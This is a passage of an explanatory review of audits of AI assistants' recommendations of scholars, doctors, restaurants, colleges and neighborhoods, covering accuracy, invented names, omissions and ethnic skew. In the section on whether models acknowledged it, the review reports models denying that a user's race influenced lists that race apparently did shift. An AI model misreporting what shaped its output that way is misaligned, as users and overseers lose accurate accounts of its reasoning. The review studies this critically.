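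Name matching causes errors in the other direction. Espín-Noboa and Méndez compared full, first, middle and last names by how similar their spelling was, and counted a pair as a match if at least five of nine comparisons passed their thresholds. The threshold for parts of a name was 0.7, which is fairly loose, since "Johnson" and "Jackson" score about 0.74. The overall rule is stricter because one similar surname isn't enough, but an invented physicist with a common name could still pass.

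The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot always tell apart people who share a name, and the resulting error probably varies by group. An invented physicist named Wei Zhang would almost certainly match someone in a large database of physicists, while one with a rare name would not. False matches may therefore raise the measured accuracy of the Asian list more than that of the Black list, even if the model invented equally many people for both.

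Despite these problems, the experiment still shows that the request for Black names produced fewer names resembling APS authors than any other ethnic version did. This is probably partly because it produced more invented people, which is how the researchers interpret it. The experiment doesn't establish how many more, because it doesn't separate invented people from real physicists outside the records. Someone could separate them by manually searching for a sample of the unmatched names in the released data.

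### Web search

Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested web search on the two Gemini models with the general request for diversity and the requests for equal representation by gender or ethnicity, but not with requests for a single group. They therefore did not measure how search changes a list of Black physicists, although current assistants often rely on search when users ask for Black-owned firms.

For the three diversity requests, the researchers compared the plain request with search alone, the diversity instruction alone, and both together. The instruction alone made the lists more diverse and closer to the APS population, but reduced accuracy and the share of usable lists. Search alone made the lists less diverse, as in the other tasks. With both, the lists were more diverse than with search alone but less diverse than with the instruction alone, and output quality suffered more. These results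 pool the three instructions, so they are not specific to ethnicity.

Search gives the model pages about real people, yet it did not fix the low accuracy of the diverse lists. The reference records may be part of the reason. A web page about promising young physicists could name real people who are too recent for the records, which end in 2020, and the score would count them as errors. The researchers did not test this. They do note that their set-up in effect measures online visibility, which tends to favor senior people and those in richer countries.

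For businesses, that last point could work either way. Search might rank firms with a good website and press coverage above equally suitable firms without them. But many web pages list Black-owned restaurants in a particular city, and probably far fewer list Black condensed-matter physicists, so a search for the restaurants is more likely to find a page that already answers the question.

### An experiment that included entrepreneurs

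Another experiment is closer to the subject of founders but did not check whether the answers were correct. In *From Minds to Models*, Guidetti and Ryan (2026) asked three older OpenAI models 14 questions. The first was "Tell me about a successful entrepreneur." Others asked for a scientist, an engineer or a brave leader, and four were about celebrations such as weddings and birthdays.

Each question had nine versions, eight that named a group (African American, Asian, European, Indigenous American, Indigenous Australian, Latino, Middle Eastern or Native American) and one that named none. The researchers submitted every version once to each model, which produced 378 answers. Only 24 of the answers were about entrepreneurs from a named group.

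Software then rated the tone of each answer on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Answers about Europeans had the highest average, 0.60, and answers about Middle Eastern people the lowest, 0.27. The versions without a group averaged 0.35. The evidence for a difference between groups is weak, although the gap looks substantial. The overall comparison was barely statistically significant when the researchers analyzed raw scores (p = 0.042) and not significant when they analyzed ranks (p = 0.145). After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no two groups differed significantly.

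Tone is also a poor measure of how well a model treats an ethnic group. An accurate account of an Indigenous Australian leader may have to describe dispossession, and software could rate it as negative even if it was admiring. Guidetti and Ryan acknowledge that they cannot use their scores to separate a model's bias from the history that a question brings up. Tone also doesn't show whether the person described exists, which matters more to someone looking for entrepreneurs.

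The experiment included two labels that often refer to the same people, "Native American" and "Indigenous American". The answers averaged 0.48 for the first and 0.51 for the second, so the choice of label hardly changed the tone. It may still have changed which entrepreneur the model named, which matters more for a list.

A follow-up by Espín-Noboa and Méndez covers 43 models and six scientific disciplines. It varies the language, location and role in the prompt but does not vary the ethnic group of the people requested. Other experiments may name a group, but accuracy scores for such requests seem to exist only for physicists.

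### From physicists to founders

A computer can check a long list of physicists against the APS records, but there is no comparable register of founders. For many small firms, an auditor will find no evidence of the founders' ethnicity.

An auditor should report those cases separately. Suppose an assistant lists 100 real firms as Latino-owned, and the auditor confirms 60, finds that 10 are not Latino-owned, and can't determine who owns the other 30. Attribute accuracy is then between 60 and 90 percent. Counting every undecided firm as an error would give 60 percent and penalize groups whose members are less likely to publicize their identity. The APS scores have a milder version of this problem, because anyone outside the records counts as an error.

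The physicist results don't show whether the drop in accuracy for Black names would be larger or smaller for businesses. A model answering from training alone might invent small firms more often than physicists, because its training data contains less text about small firms. But directories and news articles often label firms "Black-owned", whereas physics journals don't label their authors by ethnicity, so the training data may include the names of Black-owned firms next to the same words the request uses.

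They do suggest how to run the missing experiment. An auditor could ask for firms with Asian, Black, Latino and White founders in identical words, add a version that names no group, and repeat each request many times. To detect a fall in accuracy from 80 to 70 percent at the usual levels of statistical significance and power, the auditor would need about 290 independent entries per group, or 29 lists of ten firms if no firm appears twice. Varying the city and industry would work better than sending the same request 29 times, because assistants tend to repeat themselves. Checking some 1,500 firms by hand would take weeks, but software could do most of the work of checking that the firms exist, and the ownership checks could start with the firms' own websites.

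## Who appears when no group is named

An assistant's list of Black-owned restaurants is easier to judge if we know how the assistant handles a plain request for restaurants. If one in ten entries on its default lists doesn't exist, the same error rate on the Black-owned list probably has little to do with the word "Black". The default list also shows how many Black-owned restaurants the user would have seen without asking for them. Researchers have measured the ethnic mix of default lists of scientists and surgeons. For businesses, they have measured accuracy and which firms the assistants leave out, but nobody seems to have recorded who owns those firms.

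### Physicists

The most detailed figures on ethnic mix come from a 2025 audit by Espín-Noboa, Méndez, Daniele Barolo and three others. They tested six open models (four from the Llama 3 series, one Gemma and one Mixtral) without web search, and sent every request three times a day for 31 days from December 9, 2024. All six models are now well out of date.

The five kinds of request were similar to those in their later experiment. They included requests for the 5 or 100 most influential physicists and for "statistical twins", meaning scientists whose academic profile resembled a given person's.

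On average, all six models over-represented White scholars and under-represented Asian scholars relative to all authors in the APS journals. Asian names are the most common among those authors, followed by White names. Most of the models slightly over-represented Black and Latino names. Scholars based in the United States make up about 30 percent of the APS authors but more than half of the recommendations in each task.

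Three of the models often gave Asian names when asked for only five physicists, which the averages don't show. The requests for twins are not quite default requests, because the reference person's name can signal an ethnicity. Every Llama model listed Latino names as twins of a physicist with a Spanish name, so some of the extra Latino names may come from these requests.

The scientists the models recommended also had more publications, more citations and longer careers than APS authors in general, and Gemma included Nobel laureates in about half of its recommendations. This complicates the result on ethnicity, because the prompts asked for leading scientists but the comparison was with all authors. Suppose 40 percent of all authors have Asian names but only 20 percent of the most cited do, perhaps because many of the Asian authors began publishing recently. A list that is 20 percent Asian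 would then be a fair answer, but it would appear to under-represent Asian scholars by half. Barolo and colleagues show that the lists' ethnic makeup differs from the profession's, but not that the models chose White physicists over more eminent Asian ones.

### AI researchers

In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) found no significant racial skew. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4, a Chinese model, for 50 important scholars in each of four fields: machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning and natural language processing. They compared the answers with their own list of 50 scholars per field, which they had chosen using citation counts and manual screening.

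ChatGPT's and GLM's lists had a slightly lower share of White scholars than the hand-picked lists, and slightly higher shares of Asian and Latino scholars. All three models listed more scholars from developing countries than the reference lists did. None of these differences was statistically significant.

| | Physicists | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six open models | ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5, GLM-4 |
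| Times each request was sent | 93 | 3 |
| Reference population | Everyone who had published in APS journals | 50 hand-picked leading scholars per field |
| Source of ethnicity | Software that guesses from names | Software that guesses from names |
| Result | Too many White names, too few Asian ones | No significant difference |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of reference population. A list of prominent people will look more like another list of prominent people than like a whole profession. But if the reference list is of highly cited people, it already contains any bias in who becomes highly cited, so the comparison won't detect that bias when the model repeats it.

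The small sample may explain some of the rest. If about 60 percent of the scholars on a reference list of 50 are White, a comparison with another list of 50 has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 27 percentage points. Pooling the four fields would lower that threshold to about 14 points. A test like this can rule out only a large preference, although Tian and colleagues wrote that they "reject" the hypothesis that models favor White scholars.

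Guessing race from names makes real gaps harder to see. Tian and colleagues checked their labels against two other tools and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two tools agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For race, kappa was 0.56 to 0.68 with one tool and 0.33 to 0.38 with the other. For gender, it was 1 after they excluded ambiguous names. If a tool correctly labeled 80 percent of White scholars and 80 percent of everyone else, a real gap of 20 points in the White share would appear as a gap of 12.

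The models may matter too. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were commercial products, and Tian and colleagues suggest that their makers may have trained them to reduce bias. Separating this explanation from the others would require giving the same models both kinds of request. An easier first step would be to compare the existing lists of physicists with the most cited APS authors rather than with all APS authors.

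*The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers* (Tian, Liu and Bu, 2024), an earlier version of the study, also reported no significant racial skew. It shares three authors with the later version and covers the same fields with essentially the same prompts, so it adds little independent support. It gives error rates of 42.5 to 48 percent for the three models' paper recommendations, but a real paper with fewer than 100 citations counts as false.

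### Surgeons

Searching for a surgeon is closer to searching for a local business, because patients usually want one nearby. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) summarizes an audit by Haupt and colleagues, who sent chatbots 40,500 requests for orthopedic surgeons in four cities. The chatbots refused just over half the requests. Fewer than half of the recommendations the researchers coded were valid surgeons, and the valid ones skewed male and White.

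Most American orthopedic surgeons are White men, so an AI's list of them can be mostly White men without any preference for them. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026) reports an experiment with invented profiles in which models slightly favored Hispanic, South Asian and Black women over White men.

The phrasing of a request can affect whether a model refuses it, even when the request names no ethnic group. In Ibrahim and Zaki's own audit, an open model refused 64 to 84 percent of advice-style requests for doctors and nursing homes, such as which doctor it would pick for a family member, but never refused one version that asked for a list. None of these requests named an ethnic group. Someone who compares "Who is a good Black doctor for my mother?" with "List ten doctors in Denver" could therefore attribute a difference to the word "Black" when it comes from the rest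 of the sentence.

### Restaurants in Bali

To calculate how many businesses an assistant leaves out, an auditor needs a nearly complete list of them. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, built one for Canggu and Ubud, two tourist areas of Bali. He divided the map into small cells and collected every restaurant, café, bar and bakery that Google listed in each, which gave 4,776 venues.

He then sent 96 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity through their developer interfaces, with web search on. The questions came from eight imagined customers, including a remote worker looking for a café with good wifi and a couple planning a date. Each question had six wordings for each area. Pitenin collected 2,208 answers over seven days.

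The answers recommended only 689 of the venues, so 85.6 percent never appeared. Even among venues with at least 50 Google ratings, 72.6 percent never appeared. If the assistants had picked venues at random, their 9,791 recommendations would have left out only about 13 percent. Some of the concentration is reasonable, because many venues suit none of the eight customers. The most popular venue received only 1.9 percent of the recommendations.

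Pitenin compared the venues that appeared with a sample of those that didn't. His estimates below are odds ratios for whether a venue appeared at all and, separately, whether it came first among the venues in an answer. An odds ratio of 2 means twice the odds, after allowing for the other factors.

| Characteristic of the venue | Odds ratio for appearing | Odds ratio for coming first |
|---|---|---|
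| Has its own website | 1.92 | 1.33 |
| More reviews | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Lists its prices | 1.54 | 1.32 |
| More mentions on the web | 1.44 | 0.92 (not significant) |
| Higher star rating | 0.89 (not significant) | 1.17 |

For reviews, mentions and ratings, the ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between venues. A higher rating did not noticeably raise a venue's chance of appearing, but it did raise its chance of coming first if it appeared.

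Norly, the company that funded and conducted the audit, sells review-management and AI-visibility tools to hospitality businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that reviews and websites matter. Pitenin published the analysis plan before the main data collection and released the code and derived data, which makes selective reporting less likely. He also reported that a listing on Foursquare, another directory, made no detectable difference, although he had designed part of the study to test whether it would help. The odds ratios are still only associations, because a professionally run café may have both a website and other qualities that get it recommended.

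The assistants rarely invented venues. About 88 percent of the names matched the census, and Pitenin judged only one of the others, which appeared ten times, to be probably fictional. About 12 percent of the names remained unresolved, so the assistants may have invented more. They more often made the confirmed error of recommending places that had permanently closed, which happened 93 times.

The answers were also inconsistent. When Pitenin repeated the same question to the same assistant, the average Jaccard index ranged from 0.22 for Claude, whose searches he had capped at two per answer, to 0.45 for Gemini. Rewording the question without changing its meaning lowered Perplexity's index from 0.40 to 0.19, about the value for two ten-name lists that share three names. An auditor measuring how adding "Black-owned" changes a list therefore needs to compare it with the results of a neutral rewording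 as well as a repeat of the original request.

### Restaurants in American cities

*Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) reports a larger audit of restaurant recommendations in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. The researchers asked five models for ten restaurants in each of 304 neighborhoods, for 320 imagined users who differed in age, income, sex and whether they lived nearby. On average, 31.1 percent of the names matched no real restaurant in the area, and 94.2 percent of the real restaurants never appeared. The newest OpenAI model in the test, GPT-6 Luna, did better, but 24.3 percent of its names were still unmatched and it left out 91.1 percent of the real restaurants.

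Web search significantly reduced GPT-6 Luna's unmatched names in only two of the five cities, and the share of restaurants that never appeared rose in three cities.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models 100 real restaurants near each neighborhood and told them to choose ten. The models then invented almost no names. But on average, each model never chose 41.5 percent of the restaurants for any of the 320 users, whereas random choices would almost certainly have included every restaurant. All five models left out the same 18.8 percent of restaurants, compared with the 2 percent expected if their omissions were unrelated. A restaurant missing from one assistant's answers may therefore also be missing from another's.

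A restaurant's number of Yelp reviews was a far better predictor of whether it would appear than its rating was. That favors established places, but not necessarily chains. Chen and colleagues simulated what would happen if a tenth of dining decisions followed the models' recommendations. The average independent restaurant gained about $14,000 a year, while the average McDonald's lost about $42,000. Most small restaurants are independent, which could help them, but they could still be at a disadvantage if they have few reviews.

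### Doctors, nursing homes and financial advisers

Ibrahim and Zaki compared recommendations with official registers of doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisory firms in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas. For restaurants, which have no such register, they used Google Maps and covered fewer cities. Their main comparison is between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with and without web search.

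| Request | Names matched without search | Names matched with search |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care doctors | 10.8% | 63.9% |
| Nursing homes | 32.7% | 71.2% |
| Hospitals | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| Financial advisory firms | 44.1% | 51.8% |
| Restaurants | 96% | 99.5% |

A match required the right city, so a real clinic in a suburb could be counted as unmatched. Without search, 46 percent of the unmatched doctors shared a name with a real clinician somewhere else. Even so, search clearly made a large difference for doctors and nursing homes, and a small one where the model already did well from memory. Accuracy in a test of "Latino-owned" businesses could therefore vary widely, depending on whether it asked for restaurants or accountants and whether search was on.

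Without search, 4 percent of the restaurants in Ibrahim and Zaki's study didn't match, compared with 24 percent for GPT-6 Luna in the audit by Chen and colleagues. The two studies used different models, reference records and requests. Ibrahim and Zaki asked for the best restaurants in a city, while Chen and colleagues asked for ten near a particular neighborhood. The neighborhood request is harder, and it is closer to what someone asks when they want Black-owned restaurants within walking distance.

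Ibrahim and Zaki also showed that some matches are accidents. Only 4 percent of the doctors the open model named matched a clinician in the right city. Every request was for primary care, but only 11.4 percent of the matched clinicians worked in primary care, close to the 13.5 percent share among all clinicians. The model had apparently produced common names that real clinicians happened to have. The same check would work for founders. If an assistant lists Black-founded fintech firms and the matched companies are no more likely to be in fintech than other companies in the register, the matches are probably coincidences.

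Search also shifted the results toward smaller financial firms. The share of matched firms with more than 100 employees fell from 55 percent without search to 13 percent with it, and the share with a misconduct disclosure fell from 18.3 to 1.7 percent. Among all registered firms, 5.1 percent had such a disclosure.

Assistants strongly favored popular restaurants. The typical restaurant in the comparison sample had 357 Google reviews. The median recommended restaurant had 3.6 times as many when the assistant answered without search and 2.9 times as many with it, but the average rating was only about a tenth of a star higher. Google Maps results for generic searches had 4.8 times as many reviews as the typical restaurant, so an assistant can leave out most small restaurants and still favor popular ones less than the search page it replaces.

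### Shops and tradespeople

AI shopping tools recommend small retailers less often than large chains, according to an analysis by the company Vaer AI that Dasilva (2026) describes in *Lightspeed Commerce CEO*. In 460,000 shopping answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI products, large chains received 52 percent of the top recommendations and small retailers 20 percent, although each group supplied about 38 percent of the cited sources. For specific branded products, the small retailers' share fell to 10 percent.

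Adding "independent" to the request more than doubled the share of small and local retailers. This is the closest these audits come to naming a type of owner, and it suggests assistants can find many small firms they don't recommend by default. It doesn't show that "Black-owned" would work equally well, because a shop's size is usually easier to infer from its website than its owner's ethnicity. Dasilva also has a stake in the subject, because his company sells software to retailers and partnered with Vaer AI on the research.

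In a test by 8ight, ChatGPT named only 3.4 percent of the local firms with fewer than 25 reviews (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT names 3.4% of tested local firms with under 25 reviews*). That percentage means little without a comparison, because if an assistant names three plumbers in a city that has 90, the average plumber's chance of appearing is also about 3 percent. The sources the assistants cited are more informative. Claude cited Yelp in 202 of 218 answers, while ChatGPT relied more on the Better Business Bureau and licensing records, so a licensed plumber with few reviews might do better with ChatGPT.

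### Nobody recorded the owners

None of these business audits reports owners' ethnicity. Pitenin recorded reviews, websites and prices, and Chen and colleagues examined the income and education of neighborhoods. Ibrahim and Zaki say they did not measure the demographics of the recommendations. The claim that default lists put minority-owned businesses at a disadvantage is therefore an inference.

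Assistants favor firms that have more reviews and more written about them. Smaller firms tend to have less of both, and minority-owned firms are often smaller, so assistants may name them less often. McManus reasons similarly in a column first published by Black Press USA, urging Black-owned firms to gather reviews and improve their websites so that AI tools can find them. The advice is sensible for almost any small firm, but McManus doesn't measure how often Black-owned firms appear.

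Black-owned restaurants may have little or no disadvantage in assistants' answers. Black-owned firms with employees take in about a third as much as White-owned ones on average, but that gap covers every industry, and a Black-owned restaurant may have as many reviews as a White-owned one nearby. If Black-owned restaurants in some city were 0.3 standard deviations lower on Pitenin's measure of review volume, and his odds ratio of 1.64 applied there, their odds of appearing in an answer would be about 14 percent lower. If assistants also favor independent restaurants over chains, as in the simulation by Chen and colleagues, that could offset some or all of the loss.

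Two findings come a little closer to ethnicity or origin. In Chicago, Chen and colleagues found that invented names followed the divide between the North Side and the South and West Sides, where most of the city's Black residents live. But a restaurant's neighborhood doesn't reveal who owns it, and across the five cities, higher neighborhood income was associated with more invented names after the researchers controlled for other factors. In Bali, Pitenin compared his census with Foursquare's records and found that many of the places missing from the census were tiny warungs, Indonesian food stalls and family eateries. The assistants never named those stalls. Their owners are presumably mostly Indonesian, but the questions came from English-speaking visitors, many of whom wanted something a stall doesn't offer, such as a place to work on a laptop.

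A single default list also can't show whether an assistant underrepresents a group. If an assistant picked three restaurants at random in a city where 16 percent of restaurants were Black-owned, matching the national share, 59 percent of its lists would include no Black-owned restaurant.

A proper test would start with a complete list of restaurants in one city, as in Bali, and ask the owners of a random sample how they identify. Restaurants that carry Google's "Black-owned" tag would be easier to sample, but they are probably unrepresentative, as on Crunchbase. The auditor would then send an assistant many ordinary requests that name no group and compare how often each group's restaurants appeared.

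The auditor should report the comparison twice, once for all restaurants and once for restaurants with similar reviews, websites and prices. If Black-owned restaurants appeared less often overall but equally often in the second comparison, the assistant would be passing on a disadvantage in online visibility. If a gap remained, something else about the restaurants or their owners would have to explain it. Errors in matching names could distort both comparisons. In Pitenin's audit, an early version of the matching software made a Foursquare listing look like a clear advantage, and the advantage disappeared when he fixed the errors. Software that mishandled accents or transliterated names could make immigrant-owned restaurants look less visible than they are.

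If 14 percent of White-owned restaurants and 10 percent of Black-owned ones ever appeared, the auditor would need about 1,030 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Where 16 percent of restaurants are Black-owned, a simple random sample would need more than 6,400 restaurants to include that many Black-owned ones, so the auditor would probably have to pool several cities.

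## How lists change with the user's own ethnicity or location

If a user writes "Recommend Black-owned restaurants", every restaurant on the list has to have Black owners, whoever is asking. If the user instead writes "I'm Black, recommend some restaurants", the assistant has to work out whether the user's own group should affect the list at all. Researchers have measured how the user's group affects recommendations of colleges and neighborhoods, but nobody seems to have checked whether it changes who owns the businesses on a list.

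### Users who reveal their race

In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (first posted in 2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues asked seven models to recommend five colleges or five neighborhoods. The results below come from data they collected in February 2025. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the results may not hold for current models.

The college requests came from an imagined high school senior who gave their grades and test score, and sometimes a sport, a club or a job. The neighborhood requests came from a recent graduate moving to New York, Los Angeles or Chicago, with a monthly budget and a usual means of transport. The researchers combined these details in many ways and sent each model about 8,600 requests per task, or about 120,000 in total.

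Some requests gave no sign of the user's race. Others stated it at the end, with a sentence like "Keep in mind that I am Black." The rest contained indirect cues, either a dialect feature ("I be in school") or an activity, organization or place stereotypically associated with one group. To find these cues, the researchers asked the models for stereotypes, then removed any that came up for several groups or mentioned race.

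The researchers then looked up the share of people in each recommended college or neighborhood who were of the user's race. The table averages their published figures across the models. The neighborhood rows leave out Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the published table lists some of that model's college figures again as neighborhood figures.

| Share of the user's race in the recommended places | No cue | Dialect | Associated activity or place | Race stated |
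|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleges, Black users | 9% | 9% | 12% | 28% |
| Colleges, Hispanic users | 10% | 12% | 14% | 32% |
| Colleges, Asian users | 4% | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| Colleges, White users | 80% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Neighborhoods, Black users | 10% | 11% | 21% | 37% |
| Neighborhoods, Hispanic users | 30% | 32% | 40% | 47% |
| Neighborhoods, Asian users | 12% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Neighborhoods, White users | 45% | 43% | 51% | 46% |

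Stating a race other than White changed the lists a lot. The share of Black people at the recommended colleges tripled when users said they were Black. White users got much the same colleges and neighborhoods whether or not they mentioned their race, which suggests that the default lists already resembled those for White users.

In the paper's main example, the model gives a student who shows no sign of race a list of prestigious universities that historically admitted mostly White students. It gives a student who says they are Black a list of historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs), which opened before 1964 to educate Black Americans. A third student mentions only volunteering for an organization that mainly serves Black communities. The model tailors that list too, although the student may not be Black and never asked for a college with many Black students.

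Dialect made little difference. Activities and places had a larger effect, especially on neighborhoods, but some of that effect isn't stereotyping. The neighborhood requests could mention an amenity the user wanted to live near. A sensible list for someone who wants to live near a Korean supermarket will include neighborhoods with many Korean residents, whatever the user's race. This could also explain why the indirect cues changed the neighborhoods suggested to White users more than stating their race did. The college results are better evidence of stereotyping, and the indirect cues added only about three points for Black users there.

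Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found that different cues for the same group changed models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped. Results for one cue may therefore not carry over to another. For example, a user's hobbies might change an assistant's answers even if their dialect does not.

### Whether the models acknowledged it

After each list, Kantharuban and colleagues asked the model, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When users had stated a race other than White, the models usually answered yes, though larger models did so less often than smaller ones. When users had given only indirect cues about their race, the models answered yes at most 7.7 percent of the time.

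Many of the "no" answers look doubtful. When a model answered "no" to a Black user, the neighborhoods it had recommended were still about four percentage points more Black, on average, than those for users who gave no cue. For colleges, the gap was only about one point. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that models obscure the influence of race. That seems right on average, but an average doesn't show that any particular "no" was false. The amenity problem applies here too, because a "no" was correct if the Korean supermarket, rather than race, determined the list.

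Because a model's explanation of its own output is unreliable, a user who wants to know whether their race affected the list would learn more by sending the same request in a new chat without mentioning their race, preferably several times.

### Later tests

Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, ran a similar test for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns against housing discrimination. They asked seven models to suggest five zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York for a home buyer. The request described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or White, or didn't mention race, and they sent each version 20 times. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Grok 2, and most were only slightly newer than those in the earlier experiment.

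The researchers counted a model as steering if it recommended zip codes more often when more of the residents shared the buyer's race. With no other information about the buyer, at least one model steered Black and White buyers in all four cities, and Hispanic buyers in three. But this measure can overstate the effect for White buyers. If a model's default list already favors mostly White areas, its list for White buyers will count as steering even if the buyer's race did not change the list.

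Samad and colleagues found that more models usually steered buyers by race when the researchers added preferences, such as a short commute or a sense of "community", even though these gave the models more information about what the buyer wanted. A model may interpret a vague word like "community" differently for a Black buyer and a White one. The pattern varied by city and did not hold for Black buyers in Houston.

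The restaurant audit by Chen and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It did not vary users' race, but the recommendations differed clearly with users' income. When the models chose from a fixed set of 100 restaurants, customers spent more than twice as much per visit at the restaurants recommended to the richest users as at those recommended to the poorest.

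Some of that is helpful, since richer users can afford to spend more. To separate this from stereotyping, Chen and colleagues repeated the requests with the same generous budget for everyone. Eight of the 13 statistically significant differences between types of user remained. The richest users still got restaurants that cost $13.30 more per transaction than those for the poorest. These results pool two recent models with three older ones, so they don't show how much the recent ones contributed. Researchers could test the effect of race in a similar way, by stating the relevant preference in identical words for every user and checking whether the lists still differ.

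### The user's location

The user's location is usually part of a request for a restaurant, but it may be only background when they ask for an investor or a supplier, and then the assistant has to guess whether it matters. *Whose Name Comes Up? III* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, including Espín-Noboa, 2026), the 43-model follow-up to the physicist experiment, tested this with scholars.

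Each prompt gave the model a role and a country, such as "You are a PhD student seeking an advisor in Japan", then asked for one, five or ten professors in a field. The role was either a PhD student seeking an advisor or a director looking for people to hire. The prompts covered five countries, six disciplines and three languages (English, German and Spanish). The researchers sent every combination to each model ten times, for 928,800 queries in total, and compared the names with two large databases of scholars.

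| Country in the prompt | Names that matched real scholars | Matched scholars who worked in that country | Ethnic diversity | Matched scholars in the top third by publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 84% | 92% | 0.02 | 50% |
| Ecuador | 77% | 45% | 0.28 | 19% |
| Canada | 74% | 58% | 0.32 | 34% |
| Germany | 71% | 74% | 0.26 | 33% |
| South Africa | 57% | 73% | 0.28 | 20% |

Lists for South Africa were the least accurate. More than four in ten names matched no real scholar, and a quarter of the names were repeats, compared with 11 to 16 percent for the other countries. Lists for Japan were the most accurate but had almost no ethnic diversity, and they favored scholars who had published a lot.

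The low diversity for Japan may not be a fault, because nearly all the matched scholars worked in Japan, where most scholars have Japanese names, and the software put all of those names in a single "Asian" category. The high accuracy is harder to interpret. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that databases often merge different people who have the same romanized Asian name, which could make the scholars on the lists look more prolific than they are. Common names also make accidental matches more likely. The ethnicity figures are especially weak for South Africa, because the software was trained mainly on American names. Even two people who labeled 100 names by hand agreed on only 64, and they disagreed most often about whether a name was White or Black.

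The prompts did not ask for scholars who worked in the named country. A student in Ecuador may well want an advisor abroad, so the 45 percent could reflect a reasonable guess about what the student wanted. For a student who wanted a scholar in Ecuador, only about a third of the names would have been both real and in the right country, compared with about three quarters for Japan.

Language and role had almost no effect. Ethnic diversity was 0.22 in English and 0.23 in both German and Spanish. The researchers didn't test Japanese or any African language, so the result may not hold for them. Refusals also depended little on the user's details and much more on the model. Many models never refused, but QwQ 32B refused 78 percent of the time.

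List length affected accuracy more than most of the user's details did. When the researchers asked for ten scholars instead of one, the share of matched scholars who worked in the right field fell by about 42 percentage points, and the share in the named country fell by about 22 points. If businesses follow the same pattern, a user who asks for three Nigerian-founded startups would get a more accurate list than one who asks for ten.

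The country in these prompts doesn't indicate anyone's ethnicity. A user in Lagos who asks for startups may get more Nigerian founders just because the assistant favors local companies. A user who explicitly asks for Nigerian founders should get only Nigerian founders, even if the user is in London.

### One request in four versions

The difference between the user's group and the owners' group is easiest to see when the rest of the request stays the same.

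| Request | What a good answer would contain |
|---|---|
| "Recommend ten restaurants in Chicago." | Restaurants that suit most people, with no guess about the user's ethnicity |
| "Recommend ten Black-owned restaurants in Chicago." | Only restaurants with evidence of a Black owner, even if there are fewer than ten |
| "I'm Black. Recommend ten restaurants in Chicago." | Much the same restaurants as for the first request, with an offer to list Black-owned ones |
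| "I'm Black. Recommend ten Black-owned restaurants in Chicago." | The same restaurants as for the second request |

The user's group can matter in the fourth version if it affects whether they qualify for something. A Black founder who asks for investment funds for Black founders needs to know which ones they can apply to, while a journalist making the same request may only want the names. Restaurants serve everyone, so a White user who asks for Black-owned restaurants should get the same list as a Black user.

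The third version is the hard one. One argument for tailoring the list is that people usually mention things for a reason, and Kantharuban and colleagues treat "Keep in mind that I am Black" as a request to take race into account. Ignoring the user's race doesn't produce a neutral list either. In their experiment, users who didn't mention their race got lists resembling those for users who said they were White, so other users had to reveal their race to get equivalent tailoring. A Black student who would love to attend an HBCU might never see one on a default list.

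The argument against tailoring lists by race is that race is a poor guide to what a particular person wants. Tailoring can also narrow the choice far more than the user intended. When users said they were Black, the neighborhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended held only 7.8 percent of the Black residents of the three cities, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's held more than half. The models' explanations also contained stereotypes, emphasizing science and engineering programs to Asian students and agricultural programs to Black students, the latter perhaps partly because some historically Black universities, such as Florida A&M, have "Agricultural" in their names. In housing, tailoring by race can repeat the steering that the US Fair Housing Act prohibits.

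Tailoring could also hurt the businesses. In the small comparison with ChatBlackGPT, ChatGPT suggested Black-owned businesses only to Black users. If 15 percent of an assistant's users in a city are Black and it recommends a restaurant only to them, the other 85 percent won't hear about it from the assistant. An owner who wants more customers would probably prefer the assistant to recommend the restaurant to anyone who might like the food.

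On balance, the assistant should change the list when the user asks it to. Otherwise, it should offer to do so in one sentence and let the user decide. If the assistant has only inferred the user's race, for example from a mention of basketball, an offer to list Black-owned restaurants would seem odd, and it is better to leave race out. If the user has a practical need, such as a hairdresser experienced with tightly coiled hair, the assistant can search for that skill directly, whoever owns the salon.

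An auditor could send all four versions many times and record who owns the restaurants listed. Suppose 10 percent are Black-owned when the request mentions no group, and 40 percent when it mentions only that the user is Black. Mentioning the user's group has raised the share by 30 points. If the share is 90 percent in both versions that ask for Black-owned restaurants, the user's group makes no difference when the request specifies the owners' group.

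The auditor would also need a version of the request with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I'm left-handed", to allow for the effect of rewording alone. Each request should come from a new account with no saved history. Otherwise the assistant might draw on earlier chats that show the user is Black, even when the request doesn't mention it.

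## Experiments in which founders or professionals differ only in name

An assistant asked for promising startups could favor some founders because of the ethnicity or origin their names suggest, even if the user mentions no ethnic group. A correspondence experiment tests for this by presenting people who differ only in a signal of group membership, usually a name. The method comes from research on employers. In a 2004 experiment that *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* cites as a model, résumés from "Emily" or "Greg" got 50 percent more callbacks than identical résumés from "Lakisha" or "Jamal".

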